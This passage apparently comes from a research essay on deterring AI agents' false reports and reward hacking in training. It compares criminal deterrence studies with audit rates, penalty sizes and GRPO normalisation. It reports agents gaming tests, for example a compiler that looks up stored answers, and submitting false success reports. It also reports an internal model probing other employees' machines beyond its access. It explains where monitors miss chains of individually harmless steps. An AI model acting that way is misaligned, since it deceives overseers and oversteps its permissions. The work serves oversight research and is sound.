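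Longer records cost more to read, which lowers the detection probability p by limiting how many runs a developer can check. If records become ten times longer and the budget stays the same, a developer can read only a tenth as many in full. Choosing carefully which runs and steps to check can recover some of the loss.

Checks may also become less accurate as tasks get longer. In another test, *The Oversight Gap* gave monitors a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply, which made the task solvable. Average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Two of the seven fell from near-perfect accuracy on short transcripts to barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-transcript results gave no sign of the drop. A developer who measures p on short tasks could therefore badly overestimate it for long ones.

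### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose the import agent marks a slow test as "skipped" because it sometimes fails. It then updates the expected number of records to match the latest run and reports that all active tests pass. Engineers do each of these things for good reasons, but here the combination hides the lost records. A monitor that judges each step on its own may have no chance of catching this at any step. In that case r is 0, and the cumulative probability of detection stays at 0 however many steps are added.

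Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) dealt with this dependence on earlier steps in *AgentProcessBench*, for which people labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories. Once an agent made an error, every later step that relied on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the error, so a step could get the worst label even if it looked reasonable by itself. Twenty language models given the same labelling task tended to rate steps too favourably and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes.

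An auditor with access to the full history can detect somewhat more deception. Xu and colleagues compared an auditor that read only the step after each disruptive event, such as an investor's sudden deadline, with one that read the whole trajectory up to that point. The second auditor identified 7.1% more cases of deception. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases involved subtle omissions or misstatements that appeared several turns after the event. A language model made the judgements in both conditions, so some of the extra cases could be false alarms.

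OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the same problem in actual use. During limited, monitored use by staff, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. The company concluded that this was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

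OpenAI then built a monitor that watches the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. Some departures from instructions on long tasks may therefore come from forgetting rather than from an incentive to break them.

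To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low in severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines assigned to the same user without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. The comparison is imprecise because the model may not have attempted the same action in each replay, and OpenAI gave no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI said that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it had since been tuning the system to interrupt less often, an adjustment one would expect from the false-alarm arithmetic.

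The report concerns deployment, not training, and not all of the unwanted actions were deceptive. In one case the model told the user what it was doing. The report supports monitoring whole trajectories but does not show how much this would raise p for false reports.

### Evidence from long coding tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 provide some of the most relevant measurements on long tasks. Both test finished models without updating their weights, so neither shows what training would reinforce.

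Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 systems to build, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see tests that checked each required feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the *reward hacking gap*. If the visible tests set the reward, this gap would indicate how much credit the agent received for work that failed a fuller check.

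Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on projects of every size, but the largest gaps were wider on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The fit was loose, with an R-squared of 0.21, and Zhao and colleagues call lines of code only a coarse proxy for task length.

Having fewer tests per line of code may explain part of the trend. The short projects averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand. When the researchers added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database project but rose by 25 points on a C compiler, so adding such tests does not reliably narrow the gap.

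A gap can also arise without deception, and deliberate exploits were rare. In the clearest case, an agent's "compiler" looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together, as a developer might by mistake. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built without their tests and under continuous human supervision. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs.

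An earlier version of the study, included in the same paper, measured length in steps instead. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and a hidden check tested whether the improvement also sped up a full training run. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps. More steps gave the agents more chances to find changes that improved only the visible score.

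Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the number of turns and the number of deceptive runs across nine models. Limits on how often agents could query a service produced some of the longest runs but relatively few deceptive ones, possibly because the agents spent the extra turns retrying. Task types differed in number and difficulty, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

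SWE-Marathon looked directly for attempted exploits. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of 20 projects, for 1,300 runs in total. A language model helped examine every trajectory and rated it for suspicious behaviour, based on the agent's actions and not its statements. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt to exploit the environment or the tests. In 10.2% of runs (132), the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks. Rates varied by model, from 26% for GPT-5.5 to zero for MiniMax M2.7.

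None of the 132 submissions earned any reward. The benchmark's designers had prepared for cheating by hiding the final tests, checking that important files were unchanged, and using other agents to search for weaknesses before release. This result shows that strong automatic checks can work on tasks lasting hours. But p could still have been below 100%, because Desai and colleagues could count only exploits that left traces in the trajectory or set off a check. One that did neither would have looked like honest success, so they treat their rates as lower bounds.

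They also found that attempted exploits used only 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. This saving does not directly change the average reward if reward depends only on the final result, but it does if the trainer deducts reward for each step. If honest work loses 0.2 of its reward to this deduction and an exploit loses a quarter as much, the break-even detection probability for cheating instead of trying rises by 15 percentage points when S is 0. A time limit can have a similar effect, because an honest run may reach the limit before it earns any reward. Of 526 sampled failures that Desai and colleagues attributed to the agents, 31% were timeouts.

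## What studies of crime found about certain, severe and swift punishment

Real offenders usually seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, whereas the risk-neutral offender in Becker's model treats certainty and severity as interchangeable. Researchers know far less about the effect of delay.

A policy may show this pattern too if it comes from how gains and losses add up, because the same reasoning can then apply to training. But if people respond to certainty because they fear disgrace, the finding alone does not predict how a training penalty would affect a policy.

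### More police and less crime

Cities may hire police because crime is rising, so comparing police numbers with crime rates can hide the effect of policing. Researchers therefore look for sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with crime. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of this research, describes an extreme case from September 1944, when German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud changed less. Visible patrols do little to prevent fraud or false reports, so a false report is more like fraud than robbery.

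Smaller changes had similar effects. The US government raised its terrorism alert level four times between March 2002 and July 2003, and according to anecdotal reports, the number of police around the National Mall in Washington rose by 50%. Klick and Tabarrok found significantly less crime there during the high alerts. In Cincinnati, police became less active after a riot in 2001, and crime rose substantially.

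Chalfin and McCrary estimated the effect of police numbers on crime in medium to large US cities between 1960 and 2010. After correcting for errors in the police counts, they found an elasticity of roughly −0.5, so 10% more police would reduce crime by about 5%, with each crime weighted by its cost. The location of patrols also matters. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6–13%.

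Not all of these results show deterrence, because police also reduce crime by jailing offenders, who then cannot commit further crimes against the public (*incapacitation*). McCrary (2018) asks whether the effect of police numbers reflects deterrence, incapacitation or both. A training penalty does not stop the policy from acting, so any part of the effect due to incapacitation has no counterpart in training.

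Nagin attributes most of the deterrence to police acting as *sentinels*, whose presence prevents crimes. The evidence that police deter by catching offenders afterwards is weaker. For instance, faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people called well after the offender had fled.

A sentinel deters people by affecting what they see and expect, but ordinary training updates depend only on what the policy did. The best-documented way in which certainty deters people therefore does not carry over to reinforcement learning by default. It could apply to a model that recognises signs of a check and changes its output in response, but showing this would require evidence from models.

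The sentinel role also makes the risk of being caught hard to measure. Nagin notes that arrests per crime leave out the opportunities people passed up because the risk looked too high. A similar bias can arise in training even if the model doesn't anticipate being caught. Once penalties have made crude lies rare, most of the remaining lies are subtle, so the overall catch rate falls even though the checks work as well as before. A developer who saw only the lower rate might wrongly drop the checks that keep crude lies rare.

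### The chance of arrest and the chance of punishment

Punishment requires an arrest, charges, a conviction and a sanction, so its certainty is the product of the probabilities of these four steps. Nagin found that the evidence that certainty deters crime concerns almost exclusively arrest. He therefore refined the usual conclusion to say that the certainty of *apprehension* deters more than the severity of the legal consequences. Studies of policing do not show that mandatory prison sentences deter, even though such sentences also make punishment more certain.

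The steps may have different effects because an arrest does harm in itself. Whatever the court later decides, the person arrested can lose their job and face censure from family and friends. Williams and Hawkins called the resulting deterrence "fear of arrest". Later arrests may do less harm than the first. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of the economic research, notes that repeat offenders have already suffered the social consequences of being labelled criminals.

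Stigma cannot explain how a policy responds to penalties, because reward updates do not include it. But doubling the detection probability p still reduces the incentive to lie more than doubling the penalty S, because a policy caught lying loses the reward of 1 as well as receiving the penalty. With p = 20% and S = 1, a lie earns 0.6 on average. Doubling p reduces this to 0.2, while doubling S reduces it only to 0.4. Like stigma, the lost reward follows from detection and does not depend on the size of the penalty.

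This advantage is small when the penalty is already large. With p = 5% and S = 9, a lie earns 0.5 on average. Doubling p reduces that to 0, while doubling S reduces it to 0.05. The comparison also leaves out the extra resources needed to double the audits.

### Longer sentences

Durlauf and Nagin compare certainty and severity by holding pL constant, where p is the probability of receiving a sentence and L is its length. If people respond more strongly to p than to L, a government can reduce crime by making sentences shorter and more likely. The case for this change is stronger the less people respond to longer sentences.

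Nagin finds five studies of this convincing. Two examine the age at which young people move from juvenile to adult courts, where penalties are much higher. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found only a very small drop in offending at 18, which could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson found in a national survey of young people that young men thought jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely once they reached the adult age, but their self-reported offending did not clearly change. In the third study, Raphael and Ludwig examined a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal courts, where sentences were far longer. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

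California's "three strikes" law seemed to deter crime. Under the law, people with two convictions for certain serious felonies faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared them with people who had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of an offence that did not count as a strike. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence. The cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the value of the crimes prevented.

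The fifth study, a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, tested a much milder threat on people who had not paid court fines. It found that the imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short. Jail was very likely for those who did not pay, so the result is also evidence that certainty deters. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter, while lengthening a long one has little or no further effect. In a separate review, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) concluded that research on the death penalty provides no useful information about deterrence.

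The economists Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, also found far less evidence that crime responds to the severity of punishment than that it responds to police, but they called the evidence for deterrence as a whole mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to the availability of attractive legal work, a finding that depends less on human psychology than most. In training, the counterparts of attractive legal work are the chance of honest success, h, and the reward for an admitted failure, a. Raising either makes cheating less worthwhile, even if p and S stay the same.

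Some economists see stronger evidence that severity deters in an Italian pardon, which released prisoners early on the condition that they would serve the rest of their sentences if they reoffended. A study of the pardon found that for each 10% increase in the remaining sentence, released prisoners had 7.4% fewer new convictions. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, cite the study as persuasive evidence that harsher punishment deters. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, suggests another possible explanation. Prisoners with less time remaining had already served more of their sentences in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend.

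Discounting could explain why longer sentences add so little deterrence. If each year counts for 10% less than the one before, ten years in prison weigh as much as 6.5 immediate years, and twenty years as much as 8.8. Doubling the sentence then increases its weight by only about a third. A training penalty is a single number, not a series of years, so this kind of discounting cannot explain any diminishing returns from larger penalties in training.

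Some people may also be undeterred by longer sentences because they have not heard of them. But Hjalmarsson's respondents had noticed that jail became more likely, and they still did not clearly change their behaviour. Ignorance would not matter in training anyway, because a penalty can work without the model being told about it.

Studies of people who have already been to prison give little reason to expect penalties to fail in training, although they look more relevant because a policy also learns from penalties it has received. Nagin and co-authors concluded that imprisonment leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly increases it, compared with punishments outside prison. NIJ suggests that prisons may teach people to commit crime. If so, the harm comes from what people experience in prison, and a deduction of reward involves nothing comparable.

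### Swift punishment on its own

Many experts share Beccaria's belief in swift punishment. In Dušek and Traxler's survey of researchers who had published on crime in leading journals, 48% thought that swiftness played a major role in deterrence and 24% a minor one. Yet 35% knew of no evidence on the subject, and another 22% described the evidence as scarce.

Theory gives no clear prediction either. Delay makes a fine milder, because anyone who owes one gains by paying it later, but a person facing jail may prefer to get it over with. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, suggest that people prefer immediate sanctions because they dread delayed ones. In that case, delay would make the punishment worse.

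Early psychological research on children stressed that punishment should follow wrongdoing very closely. Pratt and Turanovic (2018), in *Celerity and Deterrence*, questioned the practical relevance of this research because the studies typically measured delays in seconds. Dušek and Traxler found only a few studies closer to criminal justice, and their results were mixed. Italian regions with slower courts had more crime, but a Czech reform that sped up criminal procedure had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. In a laboratory experiment, immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment worked equally well.

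Dušek and Traxler then tested swiftness separately, using speed cameras in a town near Prague. When the system was new, administrative problems unrelated to the drivers delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers had the office's software process tickets in random order, so some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. The two periods covered about 25,500 tickets, most with fines of around $40. The cameras recorded every passing car, so the researchers could follow the same cars before and after a ticket.

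After a ticket arrived, drivers were 34–44% less likely to speed, and the effect lasted. The delay did not detectably change the size of the effect, although the surveyed experts had predicted that swifter tickets would work better. However, drivers were 7–9% less likely to pay on time when the office took four weeks or more to send the ticket.

Dušek and Traxler explain both results by what drivers learn from a ticket. Any ticket, prompt or late, shows them that speeding has a cost. A late ticket also suggests that the office is inefficient and may not pursue an unpaid fine. Drivers draw this second inference by reasoning about an institution, so it does not carry over to training by default.

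The speeding result does not show that delay is harmless in training either. Each ticket stated the day, time and place of the offence, so a driver could connect an old journey with a new fine. A reward update connects a penalty with the offending text only if the trainer applies the penalty to that text. One advantage of prompt punishment does carry over to training, because it does not depend on how anyone perceives delay. Drivers kept speeding until their tickets arrived, so earlier tickets reduced speeding sooner. An earlier penalty can likewise start to suppress false reports sooner.

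### Hawaii's HOPE programme and its replication

Much of the enthusiasm for swift punishment comes from Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which Judge Steven Alm started in 2004. People on probation live in the community under conditions such as avoiding drugs and keeping appointments. Under ordinary probation, repeated violations often went unpunished until a judge revoked probation and imposed a long prison term. Under HOPE, a judge warned participants at the start that every violation would have consequences, and frequent random drug tests made violations easier to detect. The usual punishment was a few days in jail.

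A 2007 trial randomly assigned 493 high-risk probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. The National Institute of Justice reported that after a year, 13% of drug tests were positive under HOPE, compared with 46% under ordinary probation. People on HOPE also missed fewer appointments (9% compared with 23%) and had fewer new arrests.

*HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the trial's participants for more than six years. By then the difference in new charges was small, although HOPE had still roughly halved revocations. The long-term comparison probably understates any benefit, because 35% of the control group later moved to HOPE.

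By 2015, 28 US states had similar programmes. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the model with 1,504 probationers in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The researchers again randomly assigned probationers to the programme or to ordinary probation, and found almost no difference in reoffending.

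| Trial | New arrests or charges: HOPE | New arrests or charges: ordinary probation | Probation revoked: HOPE | Probation revoked: ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, one year | 21% | 47% | 7% | 15% |
| Hawaii, over six years | 42% | 47% | 13% | 27% |
| Four mainland counties | 40% | 44% | 25% | 22% |

Poor implementation does not easily explain the results. The counties followed most of the model closely, and although they struggled to hold hearings within three days of a violation, they held about three-quarters within a week. A more plausible explanation is that ordinary probation was already better in some of these places. In two counties, revocation rates under ordinary probation were only 9% and 13%, which left little room for improvement. Alm has also argued that HOPE depends on supervision with a strong focus on rehabilitation, which the sanctions only support. But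 Lattimore and colleagues note that the counties already used practices such as risk assessment and referral to treatment, as Hawaii would have done.

The replication did find that the HOPE group tested positive less often in the researchers' drug tests and missed fewer appointments with probation officers. Even so, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates programmes, classified the model as ineffective.

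HOPE participants also had more recorded violations, including more than twice as many drug violations, but this does not necessarily mean that they behaved worse. The counties gave them more than five times as many drug tests, and anyone who checks more often will find more offences. This effect does not depend on human psychology, so a developer who adds audits to a training run may also catch more lies even while the policy lies less. To measure whether lying has fallen, the developer needs a separate check that stays the same throughout, as the researchers' own drug tests did.

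### Twice-daily alcohol tests in South Dakota

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme has a more consistent record. It began with people arrested for repeated drink-driving and later expanded to other offences involving alcohol. Participants must stop drinking. Many take a breath test every morning and evening, while others wear a bracelet that detects alcohol in their sweat. Anyone who fails or misses a test typically spends a night or two in jail.

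CrimeSolutions' *South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety Project* reports that repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9% in counties that adopted the programme. The programme had no significant effect on first-time drink-driving arrests or on traffic crashes overall. *Criminal Deterrence* (Kilmer and Midgette, 2020) studied people arrested for a second or third drink-driving offence. Because judges may choose participants who differ from other offenders, the study based its estimate on whether the programme existed in the county of arrest, which individuals did not control. It estimated that participation reduced the chance of rearrest or revocation within a year by 13.7 percentage points, or 49%.

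*A Natural Experiment to Test the Effect of Sanction Certainty and Celerity* (Midgette, Kilmer and colleagues, 2020) also linked the programme to a 9% fall in arrests for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in North Dakota. *Can novel swift certain fair programs work outside pioneering jurisdictions* estimated that participation in Montana reduced rearrest for drink-driving within a year by at least 80%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Montana figure covers only participants, while the North Dakota figure covers all impaired-driving arrests in a county.

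None of these programmes isolates the effect of swiftness. Compared with ordinary supervision, 24/7 Sobriety makes drinking easier to detect, makes punishment after detection almost certain, and makes that punishment quicker and less severe. HOPE makes the same changes together. A fall in offending could therefore come from the higher chance of detection, the shorter delay or the combination. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would need to compare groups that face the same tests and penalties but wait different lengths of time for punishment. Hawken and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations tested a package and that little is known about the relative importance of its parts.

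Better detection may partly explain why 24/7 Sobriety has a better record than HOPE. Two breath tests a day make heavy drinking hard to hide, whereas the HOPE replication began with about four to six random drug tests a month. But the programmes dealt with different substances and offenders, and the 24/7 evaluations did not randomly assign individuals, so this is only a possibility. In *Saving lives and reducing crime*, Kilmer, Midgette and Nicosia (2024) say that several questions about 24/7 Sobriety remain open, despite evidence of less heavy drinking, fewer arrests and lower mortality.

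The usual argument for swift punishment is that people have *present bias*, a tendency to give too much weight to what happens now. Midgette and colleagues cite research showing that offenders, especially intoxicated drivers and people dependent on drugs, often discount future events *hyperbolically*. A standard formula divides the size of a loss by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 0.1 per day, a penalty due in 30 days weighs a quarter as much as an immediate one. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a night in jail tomorrow could deter some people more than a longer term after months of hearings.

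Reward updates do not have this bias. The discount factor applies only within an episode, so a five-point penalty in a later update is not discounted. A language model may imitate impatient reasoning from its training text, but researchers would have to test models to find out whether that affects their response to penalties.

### Learning from getting caught and getting away with it

Tyler (*Perceptual Deterrence*, 2024) concludes from a large body of research that perceived certainty is the most important factor in how sanctions affect behaviour. These perceptions can be far from accurate. Hawken and colleagues surveyed 38 people on HOPE, who thought a sanction was almost certain after a violation. Their probation officers put the chance at about 90%, but records showed sanctions for only about 65% of recorded violations. The share of all violations that led to a sanction was even lower,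 because officers did not record every violation.

HOPE thus gained some deterrence from its reputation, a bonus that a training penalty does not get by default.

A reputation for enforcement can also fade. Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 made drivers think punishment for drink-driving was more likely, and at first it appeared to deter them. According to Midgette and colleagues, the effect declined once it became clear how half-heartedly the legal system applied the law. They also cite research showing that people who have already been punished tend to see less risk of punishment than others do. They may have committed many offences without getting caught, or people who see little risk may be more likely to offend.

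A simple model shows how undetected offences can lower perceived risk. Suppose someone starts out as if they had seen five offences, one of which led to arrest, and so estimates the risk of arrest at 20%. After committing ten offences without getting caught, they have one arrest in fifteen cases and put the risk at about 7%. An arrest for the next offence raises their estimate to two in sixteen, or 12.5%, so even after being punished they see less risk than a newcomer who starts at 20%.

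Training is more like this process than like a public threat, because each rewarded lie makes further lies more likely. This can happen even if the policy never estimates p.

A driver can learn much more from a single penalty than a model typically does in training, though. The Czech cameras did not flash and had no warning signs, so a ticket could reveal a camera the driver had never noticed, and the driver could then slow down on every later trip past it. A single penalty in training changes the weights by one update, and later rewards for undetected lies can reverse the change. The penalty could have a broader effect on a model that represents the monitor and infers when it operates, but ordinary reward updates do not guarantee that a model will learn to do this.

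People also misjudge risk because they have few experiences to learn from. With a 10% chance of arrest for each offence, about 35% of people who commit ten offences will never get caught, so many of them may believe that the risk is close to zero. Mapping Ignorance describes the opposite bias, in which people overestimate rare events, so even a small change in a very low perceived risk can have a large effect on behaviour. A training run can contain far more episodes than a criminal career contains offences. If the policy tells 10,000 lies and checks catch 10% of them, about 1,000 will be penalised, and luck will make little difference to the total. Luck would matter more if very few lies were caught.

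## Frequent mild penalties and rare severe ones in training

Rare heavy penalties for lying can fail or do damage in training, for reasons unrelated to human psychology. A developer might expect them to have the same result as frequent light ones with the same average penalty per lie, because luck in which lies get caught largely evens out over a long training run. According to deterrence theory, the developer should then choose rare heavy penalties, because audits cost money and large penalties do not.

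### The case for a rare, heavy fine

Becker's argument for cheap enforcement leads to the largest possible fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can keep cutting detection and raising the fine to match until the fine equals everything an offender owns. They also observe that actual fines are far lower. In 1995, the US tax authority audited about 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the unpaid tax, so each dollar of underpayment cost a taxpayer about two cents on average.

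Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that the best fine can be below the maximum if people dislike risk. Heavy fines still deter such people, but some will offend anyway, and the small chance of financial ruin they face is a harm that counts against the policy.

This reason does not apply to training, because a gamble does not harm a model's weights. If rare heavy penalties are a poor choice in training, the explanation must be in how updates work.

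### Updates with no caught lie

Suppose each update uses 512 attempts, of which 26 (about 5%) are deceptive, and auditing a deceptive attempt always exposes it. Random audits of 2% of attempts miss all 26 with probability 0.98^26, or 59%. Random audits of 20% miss all 26 with probability 0.8^26, or 0.3%. When the audits miss all 26, every deceptive attempt earns full reward, and training reinforces it.

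Now suppose the penalty for a caught lie is 50 points of reward at the 2% audit rate and 5 points at the 20% rate. In both cases, the average loss is 1 point per lie and 26 points per update. But the standard deviation of the total loss per update, which measures how much it varies between updates, is about 36 points at the 2% rate and 10 at the 20% rate.

Long tasks lengthen the gaps between caught lies if their cost forces a developer to use fewer attempts per update. With 64 attempts and three lies per update, 94% of updates contain no caught lie at a 2% audit rate, and 51% contain none even at 20%.

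When penalties are rare but severe, many training updates contain no caught lie. This alone does not bias training, because the updates that do contain one discourage lying much more strongly, and over enough small updates the two kinds would balance. They do not balance if the training method shrinks large penalties, or if one very large update does damage that later updates do not repair.

### Dividing by the spread of the scores

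Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This division caps the effect a penalty can have. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

If eight attempts have equal scores and one of them is then penalised by d, the group's mean falls by d/8, which leaves the penalised attempt 7d/8 below it. The standard deviation is d√7/8. Dividing the attempt's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6. Because d cancels, a penalty of 0.1 produces the same advantage as a penalty of 1,000. For a group of G attempts, the advantage is −√(G − 1).

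Li and colleagues proved a version of this limit for groups with unequal scores. They used the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. With that formula, the limit for eight attempts is about −2.5. When several lies in one group are caught, training discourages each one less. A formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) implies that if two of the eight attempts receive the same penalty and the other six have equal scores, the two penalized attempts each have an advantage of only −1.6.

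The scores in a real group usually differ, and when they do, the size of a penalty has some effect. In the table below, the model repaired the import bug in three of eight attempts, admitted failure in four and lied in one. A success or an accepted lie scores 1, an admitted failure scores 0 and a caught lie scores −S.

| Outcome for the lie | Advantage of the lie | Advantage of each real repair | Advantage of each admitted failure |
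|---|---|---|---|
| Not caught | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Caught, S = 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Caught, S = 1 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| Caught, S = 4 | −2.52 | +0.73 | +0.08 |
| Caught, S = 49 | −2.64 | +0.41 | +0.35 |

Raising S from 4 to 49 hardly changes how strongly the update discourages the lie. But it nearly erases the difference in the update between repairing the bug and failing to repair it, so the policy learns very little about how to do the work.

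Without division by the group's standard deviation, catching 20% of lies at S = 4 and catching 2% at S = 49 give a lie the same average advantage (−0.43 if the trainer subtracts the mean of the other seven scores). With the division, the average is +0.30 at the 20% rate and +0.93 at the 2% rate, so training strengthens the lie either way, and far more when audits are rare. In this group, no penalty, however large, makes the average negative unless the detection probability exceeds about 27%. If the lie is the only accepted attempt in its group, the probability must exceed 50%.

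Li and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking in code show a similar pattern. The trainer divided by the standard deviation and used the researchers' targeted method to choose which attempts to audit. When audits covered 10% of the attempts that passed the first check, a penalty of S = 1 left hacking at 40–45%. A penalty of S = 4 worked only briefly: hacks fell to 2% of attempts by about the 20th update, climbed to 10% by the 40th, and reached 45% within ten updates of a continued run. Auditing 20% with the milder penalty kept late hacking below 0.3% in both runs, even though the average loss per hack was nominally smaller (0.4, compared with 0.5 for the heavier penalty). Only one run, plus its continuation, used the heavier penalty.

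The ceiling is also useful because small penalties can reach it. In another single run, Li and colleagues audited 33% of passing attempts and set S to 0.25, which was enough to suppress hacking. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, any penalty that puts a caught hack below an honest failure is scaled up to full size.

A developer can avoid the ceiling by strengthening the correction after the division. When Li and colleagues multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, auditing 10% was enough to suppress hacking in the one run they tried. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to rules, and corrected the updates directly when an audit exposed a hack. Hacks became rarer whether audits covered 25%, 50% or all of the accepted answers. Rare audits can therefore work with GRPO,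 but just increasing the penalty in the reward may not compensate for their rarity.

### When the penalty keeps its full size

If the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation, a large penalty has a large effect. This is true of the leave-one-out method from the import example, which subtracts the mean of the other attempts' scores, when it is used without the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the method's advantages then differ from those of Dr. GRPO only by a constant factor.

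In the group of three repairs, four admissions and one lie, catching the lie at S = 49 gives it an advantage of −49.4. The penalty also lowers the average against which the trainer measures the other attempts. Each real repair therefore gets +7.7, and each admitted failure gets +6.6 instead of the −0.57 it would have had if the lie had gone undetected. These increases cancel out across many groups because they do not depend on what the other attempts contain. But within a single update, one audit strongly reinforces the other seven attempts almost regardless of their quality.

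Many training setups limit such extremes. If the trainer clips rewards at −5, a caught lie that would otherwise earn −49 earns −5. The loss from being caught falls from 50 to 6, and at a 2% detection rate the average loss falls from 1 to 0.12. Clipping doesn't affect a penalty of S = 4 at a 20% rate. Some trainers instead cap the size of the whole update, which also reduces the effect of every other attempt in it. Li and colleagues note that with such caps, and with the adaptive optimisers that most trainers use, the change in the weights is not proportional to the reward. Equal average penalties then don't guarantee equal average changes in the weights.

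Noise can also reduce accuracy when the average update is correct. On number puzzles, Li and colleagues audited some groups at random and scaled up the corrections so that, for any given policy, the average update matched that of a full audit. These models solved 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with the targeted method. Models trained with a full audit stayed within about two points of the targeted method in all three runs. The loss therefore came from the randomness of the audits and how they were spread across groups, not from the average update. Li and colleagues did not identify which part of the randomness caused the loss.

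### Honest work flagged by mistake

Suppose an audit exposes 90% of the lies it examines and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. With 26 lies among 512 attempts, about 17% of the penalties fall on honest work. If training reduces the number of lies to five, that share rises to 53%, mainly because there are fewer lies to penalize. These shares do not depend on how many attempts the developer audits or on the size of the penalty.

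False alarms raise the break-even detection probability, but they are not by themselves a reason to avoid rare heavy penalties. Polinsky and Shavell find that when people are risk-neutral, the largest fine is still the cheapest to enforce. Halving the number of investigations and doubling the fine leaves both deterrence and an innocent person's average loss unchanged.

In training, a heavy penalty concentrates that loss on very few honest attempts. Suppose an audit wrongly flags a real repair and the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. At S = 49, the update discourages the repair more than 80 times as strongly as training would normally reinforce it. At S = 4, the factor is about eight. The heavy penalty is rarer, but one such update may suppress good habits, such as running an unusual test that confused the auditor.

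Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, but it also makes small penalties harsh. If eight honest repairs score the same and a false alarm deducts 0.1 from one of them, that repair's advantage is still −2.6. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting what would happen next. In groups where every attempt failed, the size of this reward cancelled out, and some advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction. Advantages could get larger than in a group of eight because the trainer compared up to 200 steps at once.

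Whether to keep the division therefore depends on how reliable the penalties are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. A monitor with frequent false alarms is closer to the noisy case.

Polinsky and Shavell explain that when investigators measure care imprecisely, people often take more precautions than the law requires, to lower the risk of a wrongful penalty. Similarly, a policy that loses reward when its honest reports look suspicious could learn to hedge every claim, which would protect it from the penalty but make its reports less useful.

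### Small lies and large ones

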